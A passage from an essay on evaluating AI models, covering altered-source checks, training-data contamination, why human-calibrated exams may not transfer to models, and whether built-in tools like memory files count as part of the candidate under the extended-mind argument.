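An evaluator can check whether a model is using the supplied text by altering that text. Suppose the real statute gives a tenant 28 days' notice, but the version in the prompt gives 35, and the instructions tell the model to apply the text as printed. A model that answers 28 was not using the text. Following the altered source is right here, unlike in *MemToC*, because the question is about what this text requires. The instructions must make that clear, or a model that sensibly corrects an apparent misprint will lose marks.

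The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private, and the EU code of practice mentions marking test data so that developers can keep it out of training. These measures help with leaked questions, but not when the model has already seen the reference book in training. For that problem, it is better to test on invented laws or laws passed after the model was trained. A closed-book test still distinguishes what a model can do from its weights alone from what it can do with help. But a correct answer to a hard question doesn't guarantee that the model has understood something, as it roughly does for a person.

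### Tests calibrated on people

Jeremy Roschelle, who studies how people learn, responded to headlines about ChatGPT passing school and law exams with a broader objection in Communications of the ACM. Test developers try out questions on people, keep those that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, and check that scores agree with other measures of the same people's abilities. Both steps use human data, so they don't guarantee that the questions separate strong models from weak ones, or that a high-scoring model has the wider abilities a person with that score would have.

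A law exam might ask candidates to state the rule on hearsay. People who can state the rule can usually also recognize hearsay in a witness's story, because they learned both in the same course, so examiners can infer the skill from knowledge of the rule. A model might have learned the rule from web pages without learning to recognize hearsay in a story, or it might do both equally well, and we cannot determine which from human data.

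Roschelle compares the chatbots to a house painter he met who had learned a lot of physics from encyclopedias but lacked a physicist's understanding of how it fits together. The comparison is dated, because his account of language models as systems built on the frequencies of word sequences poorly describes models that now solve open research problems. But the point about calibration would hold even for a machine that understood physics perfectly.

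The objection shows that inferring ability from a score requires evidence, but not that the inference is wrong. Evaluators can collect that evidence by checking whether models with higher scores also do better at the actual work. But they have far fewer models than examiners have students, and they would have to allow for the influence of model size that Kearns found.

The objection also affects decisions about tools. Examiners know from long experience that small print, slow reading and hand calculation hinder people, but evaluators cannot assume that the same things hinder models. A model may have no trouble with small print in text form but fail because of the required answer format, or because its harness cut off the start of a long document. Lovett's rule about access and target skills applies to both people and models, but evaluators have to draw up a new list of access skills for models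 and check it by experiment.

### Whether the tool is part of the thinker

All of these rules treat the tool as something outside the candidate. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool is sometimes part of the mind of the person using it. In their best-known example, Inga and Otto both want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

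Clark and Chalmers do not extend this to every tool. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking. He also wrote the entries himself because he believed them. They thought the internet would usually fail such conditions.

The best-known objection comes from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but it does not follow that the pencil thinks. On this view, Otto's notebook helps him cope with a poor memory but is not part of his memory.

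If Clark and Chalmers are right, banning a notebook from an exam looks more like removing part of the candidate's mind than keeping the test fair. The philosopher Michael Wheeler has considered what this would mean for schools, including whether they should examine pupils together with their technology. In *Cognitive Offloading and Assessment* (2020), Phillip Dawson, who researches assessment in universities, discusses how students use things outside the head to reduce mental work. He argues that teachers should decide deliberately which work students may offload in this way and tell them. Teachers can follow his advice whether or not they accept Clark and Chalmers's view.

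The argument fits some AI systems fairly well. A product that always runs with its own memory files meets the conditions of constant and easy access. OpenAI made a similar argument when it complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which deleted a model's reasoning between moves. A general web search fits much less well, because the pages change and the model did not write them. Trust alone is not a good sign that a tool fits, since the *MemToC* models also trusted tools that were wrong.

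The argument still gives a reason to count a built-in tool as part of the candidate when the claim is about the product, but it gives no reason to stop testing the weights alone. A neurologist measuring Otto's memory will ask him to put the notebook away, while a social worker assessing whether he can live alone will let him keep it, and they don't need to agree on whether the notebook is part of his mind.
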